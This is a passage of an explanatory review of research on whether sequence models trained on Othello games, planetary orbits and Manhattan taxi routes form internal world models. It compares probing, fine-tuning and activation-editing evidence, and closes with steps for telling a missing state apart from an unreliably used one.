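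The random labels may explain why the ratio fails. To get a perfect distinguishing score, a network has to treat two boards that differ by one disc as if they were unrelated. A network that represents the board square by square would tend to give such boards similar answers, which would lower its score on the test but help it count discs.

The Othello test also covers very little of the game. Two random games that reach the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could recognize identical boards by listing the moves played. To prevent this, the researchers picked one board that can arise after ten moves and used only the 210 move orders that lead to it. The scores therefore apply only to openings.

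### Grouping states by their legal next moves

If the networks do not generalize from the full state, they may generalize from a simpler version of it. Next-token training directly rewards a network for predicting legal moves, so Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states with the same legal next moves. In Myhill-Nerode terms, no continuation of length one can separate the states in such a group.

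Researchers fine-tuned a network trained on Othello games to write out the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The network had recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal next.

They then split the distinguishing score into one part for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs whose legal moves differ.

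| Network | Line walk: same legal moves | Line walk: different legal moves | Othello: same legal moves | Othello: different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at separating states that share their legal moves than states that don't, but states with the same legal moves also tend to be similar in other ways. On the line, the three middle positions share the same legal moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that confused nearby positions for any reason would show the same gap. Comparing pairs that are equally far apart, or Othello boards that differ by the same number of discs, would rule out this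 explanation.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) provide another kind of evidence in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained a transformer on random Othello games and used linear probes to read the state of each square. The probes did better on squares that affect the next legal moves than on squares that don't, and the gap grew in deeper layers. Because this comparison is between squares, it does not depend on how similar two whole boards are.

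Rofin and colleagues also traced where the training signal for each square came from. A network can learn a feature because it helps predict the next token, because later positions use it, or because the network uses the same weights at every position and the feature was useful at another one. For squares that don't affect the next move, the first influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. This explains why networks learn these squares less reliably but still learn them, as the successful edits to Othello-GPT's board suggested.

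### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) respond to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the transformer failed because of three choices in how it was trained, and that changing these choices produces a network that computes forces.

The first choice was to turn coordinates into tokens, one for each of 7,000 bins. Each token began with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The transformer had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues looked for a linear direction in the trained lists that matched the true coordinate, and the best one had an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit through these directions, it came out as a blurred cloud in which only the quadrants were recognizable. They argue that the network cannot calculate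 distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions.

The bins were too fine, at about two million kilometres each, and not too coarse. In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With fewer bins the map is better, but each prediction is less precise.

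The poor map was probably not enough to cause the failure. The measurement covers only the lists that enter the first layer and detects only linear maps. A network that predicts positions this accurately must recover them somewhere in its later layers.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to accumulating errors. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, and after a few dozen steps the predicted planet may fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. They therefore add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learns to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every dataset size they tried.

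The networks predicted better but still did not recover the forces. Finally, the researchers changed the context length, the number of earlier positions the network can see. They trained networks on simple elliptical orbits and used linear probes to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse, described by its two axes and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

| Positions the network can see | Force ($R^2$) | Shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) |
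|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long context, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the whole orbit and continue along it, much as Kepler would have done. With only two positions, it behaves more like a Newtonian simulation. The mathematics suggests why. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2.$$

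The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term adds the effect of the acceleration $\mathbf a_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions therefore needs something like the force to predict the third.

This is good evidence that the failure is not inherent to transformers. It is compatible with the original paper, which was about models as people had trained them. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa calls the finding a sign that "there seems to be a long way to go", even in basic mechanics.

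In their reply, Liu and colleagues used one planet and a star of fixed mass, so their network only had to learn how force depends on position, and it remains open whether it could also learn how force depends on mass. They also used probes instead of repeating the fine-tuning test, so their short-context network might encode the force and still fail to use it on a new task.

This result also strengthens the case against relying on accuracy. The networks with long contexts made smaller errors than those with short ones, because a fit to the whole orbit is less sensitive to noise. An evaluator who chose the most accurate network would therefore have chosen the one that represents force less well. The researchers knew to try a context of two because they already knew Newton's laws. In a field where nobody knows the laws, the accuracy score would not have led them to try it.

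A related problem affects agents that use a learned model of their environment for control tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) found that some of these agents earned high rewards although their internal predictions were poor after just a few steps. For one agent trained on 30 tasks, reward was uncorrelated with the quality of these predictions.

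### Did fine-tuning destroy what it was meant to measure?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that the orbit transformer did encode forces but fine-tuning overwrote them. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in systems unlike those in the training data.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
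|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Retraining more of the network made the predictions worse. Full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers most, and afterwards these layers carried less information about the planet's speed and distance from the star.

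Internò and colleagues trained their linear probe on examples from the broad pre-training data, but they describe the fine-tuning data as narrow, with a single value for the star's mass. Some of the gap between the probe and fine-tuning results may come from this difference in data. The criticism about using a single mass applies only to the test on our own solar system, since the 10,000 systems in the force-magnitude test had stars of many masses.

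Their claim to have recovered Newton's law is even weaker. The formula they fitted to the probe's predictions contains a $1/r^2$ term but also a sine term, and they chose it from several candidates. In another candidate, $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, the force grows with distance.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to simulate an exploding star, but the networks did it badly. A linear probe for the star's internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent, as one would expect. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned the answer from the new examples.

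These results narrow what the inductive bias probe can establish, but do not refute it. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, so they are testing the network and the fine-tuning method together. If a network encodes forces but loses them as soon as it is fine-tuned, it is a poor starting point for new physics tasks under that method, but its failure doesn't show that the information was missing beforehand. Running a linear probe on the unchanged network alongside the fine-tuning test would help to distinguish information the network never learned from information it lost in fine-tuning.

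### How the procedure and the choice of state affect the scores

The amount of fine-tuning data has a large effect. These are the scores of two of the pre-trained Othello networks:

| Fine-tuning examples | Transformer: respecting | Transformer: distinguishing | Mamba: respecting | Mamba: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
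| 500 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

With few examples, the networks give most inputs the same answer, which raises the respecting score and lowers the distinguishing score. With more examples, the respecting score falls and the distinguishing score rises. The transformer's respecting score is slightly higher than Mamba's at 10 examples and lower at 500, so a ranking based on one sample size may not hold at another. The number of training steps matters less for most networks. Between 10 and 500 steps, the transformer's respecting score fell from 0.78 to 0.71 and its distinguishing score rose from 0.59 to 0.63.

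The evaluator also has to supply the state. The finite version only uses whether two states are equal, so the discs can be labelled "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours" without changing the result. That choice of labels had made linear probes of Othello-GPT give misleading results. In the continuous version, how the state is described matters a lot, because the test relies on the assumption that simple functions of the chosen quantities should be easy to learn.

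For a planet and a star of known mass, the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the position and velocity. But a function that is linear in one description can be complicated in the other. If the original transformer represented orbits by their ellipses, as the long-context networks of Liu and colleagues did, it could have represented the full state even though Newton's quantities were hard for it to learn. Neither reply includes a network fine-tuned to predict the dimensions of the ellipse, so it remains unclear whether the transformer lacked a consistent state or had one in a form that the test did not cover.

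## What to conclude when the tests disagree: the Manhattan taxi model

Researchers still don't know what state the orbit transformer had learned, but they now have a better answer for the Manhattan taxi model trained on random walks. The model passed the next-token and distinction tests, but it failed the compression test for half of all pairs, and its routes implied a map with impossible streets. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the same model's activations and found an accurate map of Manhattan. They traced many of the model's failures to moments when it stops correctly tracking its position on that map.

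### Evidence for an internal map

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection. They then subtracted the overall average and treated the resulting direction in activation space as the feature for that intersection. To read the taxi's position on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this method identified the correct intersection 99.7 per cent of the time. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, it was right on at least 90 per cent of visits.

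To test whether the network uses this position, the researchers tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the same destination but require different moves. The prompt took the taxi to X. At layer 11, they subtracted the feature for X and added the feature for T, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the network uses the feature, its top-ranked token should become the move that leads from T to the destination.

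This happened in 93 per cent of 200 test cases. It never happened without an edit, and happened 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used the features of random intersections. Across all 24,877 possible cases, the edit worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections tested and more than half the time for 94.0 per cent. The second figure is more informative because there were about six cases per intersection, so even random edits would work at least once for roughly 39 per cent of intersections.

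A map also needs streets, so Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests for them. In the first, they inserted an intersection's feature, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. In the second, they trained linear probes to predict where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi did not make. The probes were right 89.2 per cent of the time at intersections left out of their training, compared with 0.03 per cent when the researchers shuffled the answers.

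The evidence for the streets is therefore weaker than the evidence for the intersections. On a map drawn from the top answers in the first test, about 2,100 streets would lead to the wrong place. But that test is artificial because it gives the network only one earlier position, and the network normally relies on several. On routes of 27 to 34 moves, erasing the earlier positions from the activations reduced the accuracy of reading the current position from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Erasing all but the last six left it at 91.7 per cent.

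The network also represents the direction of the destination as an angle in a two-dimensional plane of its activations, which Beckmann and colleagues call the goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18 degrees of that bearing. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of moves were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent. A test that checked only whether moves were legal would have missed this loss almost completely.

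### Superposition

The network uses 1,600 numbers to represent each token at each layer, so its activations can have at most 1,600 perpendicular directions. The map has more than 4,500 intersections, so some of their directions must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small neural networks do this when each feature is rarely active. Intersections fit that condition well because a taxi is at only one of them at a time.

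The drawback is interference: reading one feature also picks up part of the others. Suppose three features point 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only the first is active, with a strength of 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that ignores negative readings recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are both active with a strength of 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network still identifies the right features but underestimates their strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off, in which a nonlinear step suppresses small interference but shrinks the true values.

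The taxi network packs its intersections more tightly than it has to. Just 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variation among their directions, and the angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees. The average cosine is 0.67, so a true position signal of strength $w$ also produces a reading of about $0.67w$ for the nearest neighbour. The margin between the two is

$$w(1 - 0.67) = 0.33w.$$

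If noise raises the neighbour's reading above the true one by more than this margin, the network has in effect moved to the wrong intersection. This takes less noise when the signal is weaker.

### Affordance packing

The overlap is systematic, in that intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar features. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing. An affordance is something that a situation allows an agent to do, which here means a legal move. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by legal moves and found that 91 per cent of features were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. This overstates the effect somewhat, because each average includes the feature being compared with it. By a simpler measure, an intersection has the same legal moves as its nearest neighbour in feature space 61 per cent of the time.

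Affordance packing, the grouping of corners that have the same exits, makes many errors harmless. If the network confuses two such corners, its next move is still legal, and the earlier positions can help it recover its place. But because the move is legal, the next-token test doesn't detect the error. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found signs of the same grouping in their fine-tuning tests and viewed it critically, but in this network it exists alongside an accurate map.

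The model learns to group intersections by their legal moves before it learns the map. Beckmann and colleagues measured a smaller version of the model as they trained it. After 1,500 of 300,000 training steps, they could read the complete set of legal moves from its features for 87 per cent of intersections, but could reliably identify only 9 per cent of the intersections themselves. At that stage, just 3 per cent of its routes between distant points avoided illegal moves.

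### How the model loses its place

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from routes between random points in Manhattan. Those trips start a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in the training data. On such trips, the model reached its destination 81 per cent of the time and made an illegal move 8.5 per cent of the time.

On long trips, the position signal is weaker because the destination is far away, and the noise grows with the number of moves already made. Changing only the destination in the prompt from a near one to a far one weakened the signal in 86.5 per cent of cases. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the network learned this adjustment but don't know what purpose it serves.

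The network is most likely to make an illegal move when it is at least 60 moves into a trip with at least 20 still to go. Such positions make up 0.1 per cent of those in ordinary routes. In the long trips, they make up 5.4 per cent of positions but account for 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves, so an illegal move is about 24 times as likely there as elsewhere. When the researchers weakened the signal and added noise on routes where the network had the right position, it began to make illegal moves on those routes too.

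They sorted 1,681 illegal moves into four main types. The last column shows how much of the probability on illegal moves disappeared when they removed the noise but kept the true position signal.

| Type | What happens | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent slip | The true intersection is still strongest, but others add support for an illegal move | 24% | 90% |
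| Fatal slip | A wrong intersection with an overlapping feature becomes strongest | 25% | 80% |
| Full corruption | A wrong intersection with almost no overlap becomes strongest | 29% | 63% |
| Give-up slip | Late in a trip, a signal to stop is active and the noise is unusually high | 16% | 74% |

In another 6 per cent, the model gave illegal moves a total probability below 0.001, but sampling happened to pick one.

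The shares depend on where the researchers drew the lines between types. The rule for silent slips is especially easy to satisfy because it requires only that the illegal move be legal at at least one of the 12 strongest wrong intersections. A random intersection allows the move 32 per cent of the time, so 12 random ones would almost always include a match. The effect of removing the noise is better evidence. In the detour test, where the same types of failure occurred, random edits of equal size removed at most 9 per cent of the illegal probability.

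Repeated detours did their harm indirectly, by leaving the taxi far from its destination late in the trip, where the position signal was already weak. A forced move weakened the signal no more than a move the model chose.

### The compression test again

A model can fail the compression test even when it represents two histories as leading to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both histories, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because of problems that began later, during the continuations.

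To confirm this, they fixed 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

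The score falls from 0.983 to 0.167, although the researchers could read the correct intersection after both histories in all but one of the 420 cases. Continuation length can't explain the results in the bottom half of the table, where the continuations are all about the same length, even though longer continuations give the model more chances to fail.

The headline score of 0.50 therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses destinations. Vafa and colleagues drew them from the whole map, and 83 of the 146 pairs in the sample had a destination more than 40 moves away. In that sample, the score was 0.722 for destinations within 20 moves and 0.059 for those more than 60 moves away.

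Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the compression test mostly detects the same loss of position as the other tests. They cite a correlation of −0.957 between the compression score and the rate of illegal moves across the seven distances. The correlation alone is weak support, because any two quantities that change steadily with distance would be strongly correlated.

The compression test also measures whether the model accepts the same continuations after both histories, rather than whether those continuations are legal. At 31 to 45 moves, the 30 continuations for each pair contain about three illegal moves on average, yet 70 per cent of pairs pass. Either a few pairs contain most of the illegal moves, or the model often accepts the same illegal move after both histories. An early version of the smaller model scored 0.404 for compression even though only 1.8 per cent of its routes avoided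 illegal moves.

### Reinforcing the position signal

If the model fails because it tracks the taxi's location incorrectly, supplying the correct location should help. Beckmann and colleagues followed the taxi on the real map and added the correct intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
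| Trips completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The edit gives the network its position but not the streets leading out of it, so the improvement shows that the network has usable information about the streets. But the edit removes only about two-thirds of the failures on long trips and a much smaller share in the other two tests.

Some of the remaining failures may have other causes. In the detour test, about one trip in ten ends with the model stopping at the wrong place. In the compression test, a pair can fail the 0.01 threshold because of a legal but unlikely turn. The edit adds to the signal without removing the noise, so a better repair might fix more of them. On the present evidence, a weak position signal explains most of the illegal moves on long trips, but it has not been shown to explain most of the detour or compression failures.

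### Equal scores, different maps

The models trained on shortest paths are different. Beckmann and colleagues applied their tests to all three original taxi models and to two smaller ones from Teoh and colleagues, one with ordinary training and one with NextLat. All five models' scores on the next-token test round to 100 per cent.

In the table, "position" is the share of intersections that the researchers could identify on at least 90 per cent of visits. "Teleport" is the share where the edit worked more than half the time, and "streets" is the accuracy of the street probes.

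| Model | Position | Teleport | Streets | Long trips without an illegal move | Detours | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% | 0.054 |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% | 0.524 |
| Random walks, smaller | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% | 0.523 |
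| Random walks, smaller, NextLat | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% | 0.556 |

The position scores for the first two models seem to contradict Vafa and colleagues, whose probes identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in the same models. Part of the difference is that the new measure weights all intersections equally, however busy they are, and requires 90 per cent accuracy at each. The scores also depend on how the position is read from the model. For the shortest-path model, a trained probe was right 92.3 per cent of the time, compared with only 53.9 per cent for the method based on averages.

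The position scores alone are therefore weak evidence of a poor map, but the other tests provide stronger evidence. Editing the shortest-path model's position along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5 per cent of cases, compared with 35.5 per cent when editing along the averages. The street probes also did badly. Some prompts may have been unfamiliar to models trained only on efficient routes, but the gap between these models and the random-walk models is very large.

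The two shortest-path models do track the direction of the destination. Combined with some information about common routes, this may be enough for typical trips, even without an accurate map.

The smaller random-walk models show the opposite pattern, with similar maps but more reliable behaviour. On long trips, the large model had the wrong intersection as its strongest feature at 1.52 per cent of steps, compared with 0.56 per cent for the smaller model and 0.24 per cent for the NextLat one. The smaller models' longer training may explain much of this difference, which the compression scores barely reflect. The two smaller models' compression scores are also below the 0.65 and 0.71 that Teoh and colleagues reported, so results from different implementations may not be comparable.

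### Two meanings of "recovering the map"

Vafa and colleagues defined recovery by the model's behaviour. The random-walk model accepts some illegal moves, so it fails this definition whatever its activations contain. This matters for route planning, because a route with an illegal turn is useless even if the activations encode an accurate map.

It is a mistake to infer from this failure, as MIT's news article did, that the network has no accurate map. The article described the model as giving directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". The new evidence contradicts that description for the random-walk model, though it seems about right for the shortest-path models.

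Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by what is inside the network, and the random-walk model does much better by that standard. A simple function can recover the position from its activations, and editing the encoded position changes its moves as predicted. The two definitions lead to different conclusions because one concerns whether the model's output can be trusted and the other concerns why the model succeeds or fails.

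### Separating a missing state from an unreliable one

A network can also contain a state that it doesn't use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the sequence of words visited on a walk across a hidden grid, whose squares were labeled with unrelated words. The models' activations came to reflect the layout of the grid. The models reliably named a valid next word when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but they struggled when it was in the user's message, even though their activations reflected the grid just as well. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

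Decoding a model's beliefs more accurately doesn't always mean that the model uses them better, either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. After the model reasoned in writing, its actions fitted its decoded beliefs better, but the accuracy of a probe for its location fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. Moving reasoning text from one decision to another redirected the model's actions, while the edits they tried on its activations had limited effect.

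An evaluator who finds failures can separate these possibilities in four steps:

1. Check where the failures occur, for example by trip length and distance to the destination, and compare those conditions with the training data. This needs only generated sequences and some knowledge of the data. Failures concentrated in rare conditions suggest unreliable use.
2. Read the state from the activations just before each failure, using several layers and more than one method. If no method finds it, the state is probably missing or in an unexpected form.
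3. Edit the state in ordinary situations and compare the effect with that of random edits. If the output doesn't change as predicted, the representation may be inert.
4. Repeat the failed test while supplying the correct state. If the failures disappear, the network had learned the rules but lost track of the state.

The fourth step is the most direct test of unreliable use, but it requires access to the activations, a program that calculates the true state after every token, and a feature for each state. To compare the five models, Beckmann and colleagues needed up to 450,000 labelled activations per model, with 100 examples for each of about 4,500 intersections. They didn't have to retrain the network, but they did have to search for suitable layers and strengths. They read the position best at layer 18 and edited it best at layer 11, so an evaluator who tried only one layer could have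 underestimated the map.

An evaluator without access to the activations can restart the trip from the current corner, as after a detour. This takes one more query per failure. Restarting also resets the move count, which reduces the noise, so if the model then succeeds, the evaluator cannot tell whether the weak signal or the noise caused the original failure.
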